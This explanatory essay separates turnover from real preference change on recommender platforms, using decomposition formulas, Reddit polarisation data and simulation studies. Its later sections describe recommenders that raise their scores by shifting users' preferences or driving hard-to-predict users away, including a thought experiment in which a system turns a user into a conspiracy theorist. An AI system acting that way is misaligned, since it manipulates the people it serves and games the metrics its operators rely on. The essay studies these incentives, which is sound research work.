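# Did the AI change its users, or did the users change places? Telling selection from preference change

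## What would it mean for an AI system to change what people want?

Recommender systems, such as those behind social media and video feeds, are programs that choose which videos, posts or products a person sees, usually by predicting what that person will click on or watch. Researchers have asked for some years whether these systems, and more recently chatbots, also change their users' tastes. This is hard to answer because the average tastes of a platform's users can change from one year to the next even if no individual's tastes do.

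Suppose the users of a video app watch more partisan political clips than they did a year ago. The rise could have come about in at least six ways, and several of them may be at work together:

- People who already liked partisan clips joined the app.
- People who had no interest in such clips left.
- The fans of partisan clips now spend more hours on the app than they did.
- Users with a long-standing taste for partisan clips searched for them and subscribed to the channels that make them.
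- The feed puts more partisan clips on the screen, and people watch a good deal of what appears there.
- Some users have come to like partisan clips more than they used to.

Only the last of these is a change in what anybody wants. Arrivals and departures are *turnover*, which moves the average even if no individual changes. Heavier viewing by one group changes the *user mix*, the share of each kind of user in the population or in its activity. The subscribers end up with partisan clips because they already wanted them, which is *self-selection into content*. A feed with more partisan clips is a change in *exposure*, meaning what the system showed a person.

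Exposure alone can change what people watch. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of viewing on Netflix, estimates that showing a title to the average user triples the probability that she watches it, using a model that separates this effect from her own preferences. Feeds can also change because of the software. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in which a temporary intervention left users with slightly more celebrity content in their feeds afterwards, a relative increase of 1.71% in the group with the largest effect. The paper attributes this pattern to the recommender updating its model of the users, which it finds more plausible than explanations involving only the users themselves.

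*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes a change in $P(x)$, the distribution of users, from a change in $P(y|x)$, a given user's interest in different kinds of content. Here $x$ is a user and $y$ is what that user responds to. Turnover changes $P(x)$, and a viewer with new tastes changes $P(y|x)$. In practice, $y$ is usually a click, which depends on what is on the screen as well as on the person, so a change in the measured $P(y|x)$ does not necessarily show that the person wants anything new.

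### Preference, behaviour, belief and habit

*Preferences* (2006), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "Agent A prefers X to Y". For example, a viewer ranks partisan clips above or below cooking videos, local news or putting the phone away, rather than simply wanting them.

Following a proposal Paul Samuelson made in 1938, many economists have defined preference by behaviour, so that a person prefers X to Y if she picks X when she could have had Y. Critics reply that a choice is an action while a preference is a state of mind, and that people have preferences about things they cannot choose. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives the example of Marty, who would rather that no hurricane struck Puerto Rico. This dispute matters less for the video app than one might expect, because even on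 the behavioural definition, a viewer's preference has reversed only if she first chose a cooking video over a partisan clip when both were on offer, and later chose the partisan clip when both were again on offer. If last year's feed contained no partisan clips, her watching them this year does not show a reversal.

A change in the options alone can also change what someone chooses. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a dinner guest named Erna politely declines the last apple in the basket but takes it when the basket also holds an orange, even though she likes apples just as much on both occasions.

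A change in beliefs about the options can also change what people choose without changing what they want. Someone who learns that fluoride prevents cavities may switch toothpaste, though she wanted healthy teeth all along. Similarly, a viewer may switch to partisan channels because she comes to think they cover stories that other channels leave out, while still caring about the same things. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that many apparent changes in taste, including addiction and fashion, result from changes in information, prices and income, while the underlying preferences stay stable. If that were always true, an AI system could change what people believe and what things cost them, but not what they fundamentally want.

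There are decent reasons to think Stigler and Becker's argument does not hold everywhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points to appetites that vary with hormones and age, to adults who remember wanting quite different things as children, and to the idea of self-restraint, which makes little sense if wants cannot change. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also distinguishes learning from genuine value change through drift, volition or transformation, which leaves a person no better informed. Still, Stigler and Becker's argument is a useful warning to anyone reading a survey, because a new answer may reflect a new belief rather than a new want.

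A habit is behaviour that a situation triggers without the person weighing options. A viewer who opens the app in bed every night and lets the next clip play might prefer to read a novel, and might say so if asked. However, *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) describes behaviour and preference as causing changes in each other, so after a year of idle watching the viewer could come to like the clips.

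For this question, a person's preference can be defined as how she ranks two options when she knows what both are and can have either. Much of the literature uses the word more loosely. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a person's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) call the term "unconscionably vague" but accept the vagueness.

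Few studies measure preference in the strict sense. Platform logs, such as records of watch time, measure behaviour, which partly reflects habit. Companies rely on these logs because, as Franklin and colleagues report, systems based on users' own ratings predicted behaviour less well and have largely gone out of use. Surveys record stated preferences, but people may misreport what they like or respond to the wording of the question. Studies of political attitudes usually measure belief and preference together. For example, a question about how warmly someone feels toward a political party probably picks up their beliefs about the party as well as their evaluation of it.

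### The comparison that nobody can observe

Take one user, Ines, and suppose a good questionnaire could score her preference for partisan clips over other political coverage from 0 to 10. She scored 3 when she joined the app and scores 6 a year later. Those three points are *within-person change*, the difference between what the same individual wants at one time and at a later time. *Induced change* is the part of it that would not have happened without the AI system. To find it one needs another number: her score today had she spent the same year without the app. If that number is 5, the app induced one point. Written out,

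$$Y^{\text{with}} - Y^{\text{start}} = (Y^{\text{with}} - Y^{\text{without}}) + (Y^{\text{without}} - Y^{\text{start}})$$

where the left side is within-person change, the first bracket is induced change and the second bracket is what the year would have done to her anyway. For Ines, $6-3=(6-5)+(5-3)$.

The two brackets can also offset each other. If Ines had been losing interest in politics, she might have dropped from 3 to 1 without the app. If the app kept her at 3, its effect would be two points, but her within-person change would be zero, so a before-and-after comparison would miss the effect.

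This is the standard definition of a causal effect, applied to wants. *Causality*, the opening chapter of Imbens and Rubin's textbook, defines the effect of an aspirin by comparing the headache with and without the pill at the same moment. A before-and-after comparison does not define the effect, since the headache might have passed by itself. Only one of the two outcomes happens, so we can observe at most one. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and no amount of data about Ines can solve it.

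The second bracket is rarely zero for people. Over a year, Ines gets older, may lose a job or live through an election, and talks to friends who may have good arguments. Krueger and colleagues say explicitly that they do not want to prevent changes in preference that come from good arguments or evidence. An election campaign could raise interest in partisan clips across a country, including among people who have never opened the app.

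"Without the app" also needs to be specified. Ines might have watched television instead, used a rival app, or used the same app with clips in order of date, and each alternative gives its own $Y^{\text{without}}$. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) used a recommender that picks at random to stand in for having no recommender. Their users were simulated, so they could run the same group through several recommenders and observe each outcome. Preferences drifted even under random recommendations. Under a recommender trained for long-term engagement, preferences clustered in one region of the preference space. Carroll and colleagues had chosen a setting in which such a system would act on its incentive to shift preferences, so the result shows what induced change would look like but is little evidence of how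 common it is among real people. Ashton and Franklin find the reasoning promising but object to using random recommendations as the measure of what is natural.

The comparison also depends on what other people do. If Ines gives up the app while her friends keep it, she will hear about the clips over dinner, so the app will still have some influence on her. Hernán and Robins's textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) calls this interference, and explains that when one person's treatment affects another's outcome, the effect on an individual is not well defined until we specify what everyone else is doing. Removing the app from Ines alone can therefore affect her differently than removing it from her whole town.

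### Averages over many people

Since the effect on Ines can't be measured, studies estimate an average effect over many people, which can hide effects on individuals. *Causal Inference* illustrates this with an imaginary group of twenty Greek gods and their relatives, in which ten die if all of them receive a heart transplant and ten die if none does. The average effect is zero, but the operation kills six who would have lived and saves six who would have died. Similarly, a feed that drew some viewers toward partisan clips and pushed as many away could show no average effect and so look harmless.

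Comparing people who use the app with people who do not can give a misleading estimate of its average effect because of *confounding*, which occurs when something else influences both who uses the app and what they want. For example, excitement about an election may lead people to install the app and also make them more partisan. Users would then differ from non-users even if the app had no effect on anyone.

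*Random assignment* deals with this by letting chance determine who gets the feed. In a large enough group, people with and without the feed will be similar on average at the start, even in ways nobody measured. A later difference between their average preferences then estimates the average change the feed induced, though it doesn't identify which individuals changed because of it.

*Panel data* are repeated measurements of the same people. If the same thousand viewers answer the same questions in January and December, turnover cannot explain a difference between their answers, and researchers can measure how each person changed. But a panel does not show how their answers would have changed without the app. An election during the year, for example, would also change some viewers' answers, and more rounds of questions would not provide this information.

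### Changed users or a changed audience

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If partisan viewing on the app rose only because moderates left, nobody's politics changed. Redesigning the feed to protect users from influence would then address a harm that didn't happen, and the operator would do better to find out why the moderates left. If users did change, they keep their new preferences at work and when they vote, and winning back the moderates doesn't help them.

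One proposal for users who have changed is to alter what the recommender optimises. Carroll and colleagues added a penalty to their simulated system for shifting users' preferences away from their initial ones or from those that random recommendations would have produced. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28 on their scale, while the value of the chosen items, judged by users' initial preferences, rose from about zero to 6.21. This looks like a good trade if real users behave anything like the simulated ones.

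User satisfaction is a poor guide to whether such a remedy is needed. In a thought experiment from the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues, a user called Bob dislikes conspiracy content but would come to like it after seeing some. The system loses 100 points of approval the first time it shows him this content and gains 100 each time after that. Over any run longer than two steps, a system that maximises the total approval Bob gives along the way will turn him into a conspiracy theorist who approves of the result.

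Finding an induced change also does not settle whether anyone should undo it. Ashton and Franklin argue that this depends on meta-preferences, a person's preferences about their own preferences, and that causal analysis alone cannot reveal them. One of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them. A recommender that made him like mushrooms would benefit him by changing his preferences.

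## How can the average user change when no individual does?

Turnover can change a platform's average while each user stays the same. The average can rise even if every user present at both dates declines on the same measure.

### Splitting a change into stayers, entrants and leavers

Suppose the video app has 1,000 users in year 1. Of these, 800 are light viewers of partisan clips, who spend 10% of their viewing time on them, and 200 are heavy viewers, who spend 50%. By year 2, 300 of the light viewers have left, and everyone who remains spends a slightly smaller share of their time on partisan clips. In the same period, 500 people have joined who spend 55% of their time on them.

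| | Users, year 1 | Partisan share, year 1 | Users, year 2 | Partisan share, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light viewers who stay | 500 | 10% | 500 | 8% |
| Heavy viewers who stay | 200 | 50% | 200 | 45% |
| Light viewers who leave | 300 | 10% | – | – |
| Newcomers | – | – | 500 | 55% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 18% | 1,200 | 33.75% |

Every user who was there in both years now spends a smaller share of their viewing on partisan politics, yet the average user's share has nearly doubled. A chart of that average would look like a population turning to partisan politics.

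People observed at both the start and the end of a period are *stayers*. Those who joined in between are entrants, and those who left are leavers. Let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be the stayers' average at the start and the end, $L_1$ the leavers' average at the start, and $E_2$ the entrants' average at the end. If leavers make up a share $l$ of the users at the start, and entrants a share $e$ of the users at the end, the overall averages are

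$$A_1 = (1-l)S_1 + lL_1 = S_1 + l(L_1 - S_1)$$

$$A_2 = (1-e)S_2 + eE_2 = S_2 + e(E_2 - S_2)$$

Subtracting one from the other gives

$$A_2 - A_1 = (S_2 - S_1) + e(E_2 - S_2) - l(L_1 - S_1)$$

This decomposition is exact. The stayers' change, $S_2 - S_1$, is the average within-person change among people present at both dates. The entrants' term depends on how many people joined and how much they differ from the stayers at the second date. The leavers' term has a minus sign because the overall average rises when people who were below the stayers' average leave.

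In the example, the stayers' average falls from 21.43% to 18.57%, which lowers the overall average by 2.86 points. Entrants make up five twelfths of the users in year 2 and average 36.43 points more than the stayers, which adds 15.18 points. Leavers were 30% of the users in year 1 and averaged 11.43 points less than the stayers, so their departure adds 3.43 points. Together, these changes produce the observed rise of 15.75 points. Even if nobody had joined, the average would have risen slightly, from 18% to 18.57%, because losing the light viewers outweighs the decline among everyone else. These effects can also cancel out, so a flat average is not evidence that individuals stayed the same.

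Biologists use a close relative of this formula. The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, splits the change in a population's average trait into a part due to selection and a part due to change between parents and offspring. If $z_i$ is the trait of individual $i$ and $w_i$ is the number of descendants that individual leaves, then

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w_i, z_i)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w_i \, \Delta z_i)}{\bar w}$$

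The equation can be applied to the app by treating each stayer as their own single descendant, so that $w_i$ is 1 for a stayer and 0 for a leaver. The covariance part then equals $S_1 - A_1$, which is the leavers' term, and the other part equals the stayers' change. With the numbers above, they are 3.43 and -2.86. The analogy doesn't cover entrants, because the original equation assumes that everyone in the later population descends from someone in the earlier one. A person who installs the app in June has no ancestor on it, so entrants need a term of their own.

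### Counting hours instead of users

The example gives every user equal weight, but platforms more often report shares of total viewing or of all comments, which give heavy users more weight. A change in which users are most active can then move the average, even among users who stay on the platform.

Suppose everyone watches for one hour a day in year 1, and in year 2 the 200 heavy viewers watch for three hours while everyone else still watches for one. The partisan share of the stayers' total viewing time rises from 21.43% to 28.18%. Calculating the stayers' term on hours therefore changes it from negative to positive (6.75 points), even though each stayer spends a smaller share of their own time on partisan clips.

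Economists have worked on the same problem with factories. A country's average productivity can rise because existing firms improve, because the better ones take on more of the workers, or because weak firms close and strong ones open. Melitz and Polanec (2015), in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, use the split derived above, with firms in place of users and market shares as the weights, and then divide the survivors' part in two:

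$$S_2 - S_1 = \Delta \bar x_S + \Delta \mathrm{cov}_S$$

Here $\Delta \bar x_S$ is the change in the survivors' plain average, in which each counts once. The covariance measures how far the larger firms are also the more productive ones or, for the app, how far the people who watch most also watch the most partisan content. The plain average contributes -2.86 points and the covariance 9.61, which add up to the 6.75. Only the plain average describes what happened to a typical stayer.

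Melitz and Polanec also explain why newcomers should be compared with stayers at the same date. A popular older method compares newcomers with the previous period's overall average. Suppose every stayer goes from 20% partisan viewing to 30%, and newcomers, who make up 40% of users at the end, also watch 30%. Removing the newcomers would not change the final average, so their contribution should be zero. The older method attributes 4 of the 10 points to them because they are above the previous average, even though the stayers are now above it by the same amount.

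The difference can be large in real data. Labour productivity in Slovenian manufacturing rose by about 50 points on a logarithmic scale between 1995 and 2000, and firms that had entered since 1995 were less productive than the survivors in every year. Melitz and Polanec put the entrants' contribution to this rise at -2.25 points, while the method that uses the 1995 average as its benchmark gives +9.90.

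### Simpson's paradox and the people who remain

Reddit, a discussion site made up of many thousands of communities called subreddits, has an unusually complete public record, which provided an example of an average moving in the opposite direction to its parts. *Averaging Gone Wrong* (Barbosa, Cosley and colleagues, 2015) analysed about 1.17 billion comments from October 2007 to December 2014. The average comment shrank from 220 (presumably characters) in 2007 to 174 in 2013. Someone running the site might have concluded that its users were losing interest or that short comments had become the norm.

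Barbosa and colleagues then sorted users into *cohorts* (groups of people who joined in the same period) by the calendar year of their first post. The figures below are average comment lengths.

| Year | Joined 2008 | Joined 2009 | Joined 2010 | Joined 2011 | Joined 2012 | Joined 2013 | All users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 204 | 189 | 184 | – | – | – | 193 |
| 2011 | 211 | 199 | 184 | 167 | – | – | 182 |
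| 2012 | 221 | 212 | 197 | 173 | 167 | – | 178 |
| 2013 | 225 | 214 | 199 | 177 | 167 | 164 | 174 |

After an early drop in comment length, which was sharp, users in each cohort wrote longer comments over the years. But later cohorts generally wrote shorter comments than earlier ones, and because Reddit was growing very fast, newer cohorts wrote a large share of all comments. This is an example of *Simpson's paradox*, in which a trend in pooled data disappears or reverses when the data are divided into groups.

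Dividing users by cohort is not enough, since a cohort's average can change just because some members leave. This is called *survivorship*. On Reddit, the average number of posts per active user increases with time since joining. Barbosa and colleagues separated users by how long they eventually stayed and found that the increase came mostly from less active people quitting. Those who lasted for years had posted a lot from the beginning and did not post more as time went on.

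The same check gives decent evidence that continuing users started writing longer comments, though the study can't show why. Within each cohort, people who wrote longer comments tended to leave sooner, so departures should have lowered the average length. Instead, the average rose, both among users who stayed briefly and among those who stayed longer.

Survivorship can also give a false picture of how people respond to what they see. *Computational Social Scientist Beware* (Lerman, 2017) describes an example from Twitter. Among users who followed similar numbers of accounts, each additional exposure to a piece of information made sharing it more likely. But when all users were pooled, people appeared less likely to share something after many of the accounts they followed had already shared it. This happened because users who follow a great many accounts receive more exposures but respond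 less to each one, since so much else competes for their attention, and they are nearly the only users left in the data at high numbers of exposures.

Lerman suggests testing for this by shuffling the data to remove any real link between the outcome and, say, elapsed time, then looking for the trend again. On the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, answers that people wrote later in a sitting seemed better, judging by how often the asker accepted them as the best answer. After Lerman shuffled the time gaps between answers, which made the boundaries of each sitting arbitrary, the improvement remained in the pooled data but largely vanished among sittings of equal length. The apparent improvement therefore came from differences between people, since those who write many answers in one sitting tend to write better ones. Among sittings of the same length in the original data, quality fell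 as people went on.

Survivorship can also affect a panel survey or an experiment if the people who drop out differ from those who answer the last questionnaire.

### Reddit's polarisation in 2016

The best-known study of turnover and political change online is Waller and Anderson's *Quantifying social organization and political polarization in online platforms* (2021). They examined whether political discussion on Reddit had become more extreme and, if so, whether users had moved toward the extremes or more extreme users had arrived. They used 5.1 billion comments by 34.7 million users, essentially everything posted from 2005 to 2018 in the 10,006 largest communities.

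Waller and Anderson scored communities by who commented in them, not by the political content of the comments. A neural network placed each community at a point in a 150-dimensional space, so that communities with similar commenters ended up close together. They then took the direction from r/democrats to r/Conservative, averaged it with the directions between nine similar pairs that an algorithm found, and measured each community's position along the result. A score of 0 means the average community, and 1 means one standard deviation to the right of it. As a check, they hand-labelled 50 communities whose descriptions gave a clear political side, and the labels matched the scores closely (a correlation of 0.92).

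Each comment takes the score of the community it appears in, so a left-wing user's comments in a right-wing community count as right-wing activity, even if the user went there to argue. A comment's polarisation is the distance of that score from zero. The analysis covers only comments in the 553 communities that count as political.

By this measure, average polarisation stayed between 1.08 and 1.28 from 2012 to the end of 2015. It then rose to 1.86 in November 2016, the month of the US presidential election, and remained above 1.44 through 2018. Communities on the far left and far right accounted for 2.8% of political activity in January 2015 and 24.8% in November 2016. The increase was entirely on the right, where average polarisation rose from 2.12 to 3.55 in the year to the election. On the left, it fell slightly, from 1.60 to 1.57.

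To separate turnover from individual change, Waller and Anderson sorted users into cohorts by the year of their first comment in a political community. Outside 2016, polarisation within a cohort usually stayed level or fell from one year to the next. They also compared the same users in months a year apart, including only users who had made at least ten comments in each month. Before 2016, between 1.9% and 3.3% of these users had moved at least one standard deviation toward the extremes. This share peaked at 11.3% in November 2016.

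From the start, the 2016 cohort was more polarised than earlier ones. It produced 38% of that year's political activity, and the platform's polarisation rose 2.17 times as much as it would have if these newcomers had arrived with the 2015 average level of polarisation. Waller and Anderson add in their plain-language account, *Quantifying social media's social structure*, that the 2017 and 2018 cohorts were less polarised than the 2016 cohort but still more polarised than the older ones.

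### Did individual Redditors really not change?

In *Reddit experienced a huge spike in political polarization in 2016*, a University of Toronto Scarborough news article, Campbell quotes a stronger claim from Anderson. Anderson says that "platform polarization is not being driven by people themselves changing" and that the platform's composition changes instead. Anderson also says in the article that some existing users did polarise in 2016. The stronger claim fairly summarises most years in the data, but it fits 2016 badly.

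Setting the newcomers' polarisation to the 2015 average shrinks the rise by a factor of 2.17, leaving about 46% of it (1/2.17 ≈ 0.46). That remainder comes from the activity of existing users.

The 46% figure probably understates existing users' part in the rise, because Waller and Anderson compare both groups with the previous year's overall average, the benchmark Melitz and Polanec object to. The published figures allow a rough recalculation. If the whole rise is set at 100, newcomers contributed 54 with 38% of the activity, so their average was about 142 above the 2015 level. Existing users contributed 46 with 62% of the activity, so theirs was about 74 above it. The gap is 68, and 38% of 68 is 26. On the split derived earlier, the newcomers' greater extremity therefore accounts for about 26% of the rise. The other 74% or so would have happened without them if existing users had behaved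 the same way.

This also corrects a slip in Campbell, who describes the rise as 2.17 times what it would have been if no new users had appeared. The study's figure assumes that the newcomers came but were no more polarised than Reddit had been in 2015. The actual rise was only about 1.35 times what it would have been if they had not come and nothing else had changed.

This evidence doesn't show that individual change explains 74% of the rise, because that figure also includes departures and existing users with extreme tastes who commented more. Every active cohort polarised together during 2016, which makes it unlikely that only the newcomers were different. But a cohort's average can also rise because its moderates stopped commenting, even if no individual's tastes change.

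Comparing the same users a year apart avoids the effect of turnover, and the low percentages it produces are the best evidence for the popular summary. But those percentages count only users who moved by at least one standard deviation. The platform's whole rise, from somewhere between 1.08 and 1.28 to a peak of 1.86, was less than 0.8 of a standard deviation, so if every user had moved by that amount, the measure would have shown 0%. Waller and Anderson report similar results with other thresholds, but many users could still have made smaller moves. The 11.3% figure also amounts to roughly one user in nine over a single year.

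A "new" user may also not be new to Reddit. Waller and Anderson count users as new if they first commented in a political community less than a year earlier. Someone who had discussed video games on Reddit since 2010 and took up politics in 2016 is therefore a new user, which Waller and Anderson acknowledge by writing "new and newly political". If that person went from no political comments to regular ones in r/The_Donald, a community for Donald Trump's supporters, this may well be a within-person change, but it could equally be an old interest that they began to express there during the campaign. Waller and Anderson checked whether people tended to come through communities that lean one way without being openly political. In any month, at most 27% of users active in openly partisan communities had earlier commented in implicitly left-wing ones, and at most 27% had earlier commented in implicitly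 right-wing ones. This limits how common that route can have been, but does not rule out others.

The measure also misses some changes because it gives each community one score for the whole period. If a community and its members drift to the right together, the members' measured polarisation doesn't change, because they still comment in the same place. Waller and Anderson acknowledge that they assume communities are stable, and expect large shifts in membership to be exceptional because most communities have a fixed topic. That assumption seems less reasonable for political forums in an election year than for a forum about carpentry. Drift also has more time to build up when other researchers apply the measure to later years. *Moralizing partisanship when surrounded by copartisans versus in mixed company* uses it to sort communities in an analysis of users active from 2006 to 2022.

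Newcomers mattered a great deal in 2016, and existing users' activity moved in the same direction, by perhaps half as much. We can't tell from the published figures how much of that movement came from individual people changing where they comment. Reddit also made little use of personalised recommendations in those years, which is one reason Waller and Anderson chose it, so we can learn little from the episode about what a recommender does to people.

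### Turnover on other platforms

A more recent decomposition comes from Mastodon, a social network of many independent servers. In *AI and Mathematical Work on Mastodon*, Uchiba and Miyazaki (2026) followed 1,002 accounts whose profiles indicated mathematical research or study. Between January and September 2026, the share of these accounts' posts that were about AI in mathematics rose from 1.1% to 11.5%, and the number of accounts writing such posts rose from 10 to 59.

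The content of the discussion changed too. Between July and September, the share of these posts about what AI systems can do, or how useful they are, fell from 48.1% to 28.4%, while the share about social and institutional concerns grew. Uchiba and Miyazaki split the change into four parts: what continuing accounts wrote about, how much weight each of those accounts had, entry, and exit. Much of the shift toward social and institutional concerns came from changes in who was posting. The number of posts on capability and usefulness rose from 75 to 99, but their share fell because the total number of posts more than doubled. The changing shares therefore don't by themselves show that individual mathematicians became less interested in capabilities or more worried about their profession.

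As on Reddit, the entrants are not necessarily new to the platform. An account counts as entering if it posted on the subject in September but not in July, so its owner may have been on Mastodon for years and only recently started to care about AI, or to say so. The roster also has survivorship bias, because Uchiba and Miyazaki drew it from profile directories at the start of October and so missed anyone who had deleted their account earlier in the year. They call the July–September comparison exploratory. A language model did all the labelling, its accuracy was not checked against human coding, and the number of contributors is small. The result illustrates the method well but is weaker evidence about mathematicians.

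Turnover matters more when entrants and leavers make up a larger share of users, and on some platforms these shares are very large. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025) examines Voat, a site that took in waves of users after Reddit banned some of its communities. Newcomers made up 60–80% of Voat's active users in most periods, while the number of existing users shrank from about 800 in 2015 to about 200 by 2020. If 70% of users are newcomers who differ from stayers by ten points, they move the average by seven points, so Voat's average mostly reflects who had just arrived.

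The user bases of mainstream platforms change more slowly, but the changes still accumulate. *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020-2024* (2025) reports that, in national election surveys, the share of Americans who use no social media grew over four years by roughly 12 percentage points among those aged 65 and over and by about 7 points among those aged 18 to 29. Surveys of "social media users" in 2020 and 2024 therefore describe somewhat different groups of people.

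However many people move, they change the average only if they differ from those who stay, since otherwise the entrants' and leavers' terms are zero. They often do differ in the trait being studied. Quelle, Denker and colleagues (2025), in *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration*, matched 276,431 scholars on Twitter/X to accounts on Bluesky, a rival network whose users are largely left of centre. Scholars who expressed political views in public were more likely to move. If they then post less on X, political talk among academics there will decline even if no one has lost interest in politics.

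### Why the split does not identify causes

The split is arithmetic, so it holds whatever produced the numbers. Each of its terms is easy to mistake for a causal effect.

The stayers' change is within-person change, but as with Ines, it does not show what the app caused. Even with the fall of 2.86 points in the worked example, the app could still have pushed the stayers toward partisan clips, if they would have dropped further without it.

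The entrants' term has a similar limit. Melitz and Polanec describe it as the change that comes from adding or removing the entrants, but this holds only if everyone else would have behaved the same without them. That is doubtful on a social platform, where newcomers write posts that existing users read and fill communities that existing users can then join. If the newcomers of 2016 made r/The_Donald lively enough to attract long-standing Redditors, turnover caused part of the existing users' movement, even though it is counted under the stayers. Existing users may also have built the community that drew the newcomers in. Or the election campaign may have caused both the newcomers' arrival and the existing users' movement, which would fit Waller and Anderson's finding that polarisation followed outside events and was unrelated to how long people had been active on Reddit. The 38% and the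 2.17 are compatible with all of these explanations.

The data on leavers end when they go. Their term uses how partisan they were at the start, and someone who quit the video app in March may have become more or less partisan by December. The term also doesn't show why they left. The 300 light viewers may have left because they got busy, a rival app appeared, or the feed kept showing them partisan clips they disliked. In that last case, the system raised the average among its users without changing anyone's views.

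## Can a system raise its score by changing who its users are?

If the feed drove away some of the 300 light viewers who left the video app, then the system caused some of the selection that can look like preference change. That selection can also improve the figures a company uses to judge the system.

Suppose the company scores its recommender by how often it correctly predicts a user's next click. Of 1,000 users, 600 have steady habits, and the system predicts their clicks correctly 80% of the time. The other 400 are erratic, and its accuracy for them is 40%, so its overall accuracy is 64%. If 300 of the erratic users leave, overall accuracy rises to 74.3%, although the predictions are no better for anyone. If those 300 instead stay and become as predictable as the steady users, it rises to 76%.

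A system gains by driving people away only if it is scored by an average. If each user clicks once, the number of correct predictions falls from 640 to 520 when the erratic users leave, but rises to 760 when they become predictable instead. A company therefore has a reason to keep erratic users if it counts total clicks or hours, but not if it looks only at accuracy.

### Auto-induced distributional shift

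Krueger and colleagues introduced the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change in the distribution of an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm itself causes. If a crash-prediction model trained on summer data is used on snowy roads, the weather causes the shift. A collision alarm that makes drivers brake changes its own inputs, as its designers intend. Krueger and colleagues object when a system gains from a shift its designers did not intend. For example, a news recommender meant to predict readers' interests might score better because it ends up with readers who are easier to predict.

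The two kinds of change described earlier have standard names. A change in the user base, $P(x)$, is called *covariate shift*. For example, a media outlet that publishes inflammatory articles may attract readers with extreme views and alienate moderates. A change in a given user's interests, $P(y|x)$, is called *concept shift*. Krueger and colleagues give the example that people find a fake news story more believable after seeing it once, which presumably makes them more interested in similar stories.

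Engineers use this split more loosely. *Inherit4Rec* (2026), a paper on industrial recommenders, attributes shifts in $P(X)$ to changes in the user population, the available items, and exposure. An engineer may therefore report covariate shift when the users are the same and only their feed has changed.

A system that could gain from a change in who its users are will not necessarily learn to cause one. If some users are easier to predict than others, the system has an incentive to drive the difficult ones away. But an algorithm that adjusts only to its error on the current click gets no signal about who comes back later, so its training doesn't directly reward driving anyone away. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive *hidden*. A second process that compares several recommenders over a longer period can reveal the incentive, because recommenders with easier users will tend to have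 better results.

### A simulated news feed

Krueger and colleagues tested this in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article. Each user type $x$ has a loyalty score $g_x$, which determines how often its members visit, and an interest $W_{x,y}$ in each article type $y$. Each time step goes as follows:

1. The simulation draws a visitor, with the probability of each type proportional to $e^{g_x}$.
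2. The recommender, a small neural network, receives the visitor's type and chooses an article type $\hat y$ for the top position.
3. The visitor clicks on an article according to their interests, and the network adjusts its parameters to predict such clicks better.
4. The visitor type's loyalty and interests change:

$$g_x \leftarrow g_x + \alpha_1 W_{x,\hat y}, \qquad W_{x,\hat y} \leftarrow W_{x,\hat y} + \alpha_2$$

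The simulation then rescales the type's interests so that their squares add up to 1. The first rule produces covariate shift, because visitors who like the top article come back more often and those who dislike it come back less often. The second produces concept shift, because showing an article always increases interest in its type, even if the visitor clicked on something else. Krueger and colleagues set $\alpha_1$ to 0.03 and $\alpha_2$ to 0.003.

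The loyalty rule reinforces itself, because a type that gains loyalty visits more often and so has more chances to gain loyalty. A visit can raise loyalty by at most 0.03, so a type could gain three points in about 100 visits. If the other nine types all stayed at the same starting loyalty, that type would then be about 20 times as likely to visit as any one of them ($e^3 \approx 20$) and would make up 69% of visitors.

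To add the longer-term comparison, Krueger and colleagues used *population-based training*, with 20 recommenders running in parallel, each with its own copy of the same initial user population. Every ten steps, an outer loop ranked the recommenders by accuracy and replaced the worst four with copies of the best four. They ran 20 trials, using the same random seeds with and without this loop.

With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster, the user base and users' interests changed faster, and interests changed more overall. The user base typically collapsed to a single type after a few hundred steps. At low accuracy, recommenders with the outer loop caused less shift than ordinary ones, and they caused more only above 60% accuracy. Krueger and colleagues suggest that only fairly strong predictors can take advantage of the incentive. However, a more uniform user base is probably easier to predict,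 so accuracy may partly be a result of the shift.

Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called *context swapping*, which rotates the recommenders among the copies of the population. If a recommender makes its users easier to predict, those users then pass to a competitor. This worked in a much simpler test, in which a model predicted two random numbers and could make one of them less variable in future by predicting the other badly. In the news simulation, it did not noticeably reduce the shift under population-based training. Krueger and colleagues think it suits this setting poorly because the copies of the population grow different over time, so what works for one may not work for another.

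Krueger and colleagues wrote into their simulation's rules that recommenders can change users and drive them away, so the simulation is not evidence that real recommenders do either. They found that a different training procedure can increase these effects even when the performance measure stays the same. That finding depends on the settings. It held when the initial user mix was roughly even and loyalty changed faster than interests, so we can't use the simulation to learn which kind of shift is more common on a real platform.

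### What happens when dissatisfied users leave

Ordinary retraining can also change who the users are, without any outer loop. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, model a service that repeatedly retrains on whoever is still using it. The expected number of users from group $k$ is

$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu(R_k) + b_k$$

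where $R_k$ is the group's average error under the current model, $\nu$ is the fraction of users who stay (which falls as error rises), and $b_k$ is the number of newcomers. Retraining minimises the average error over all current users, which gives larger groups more weight.

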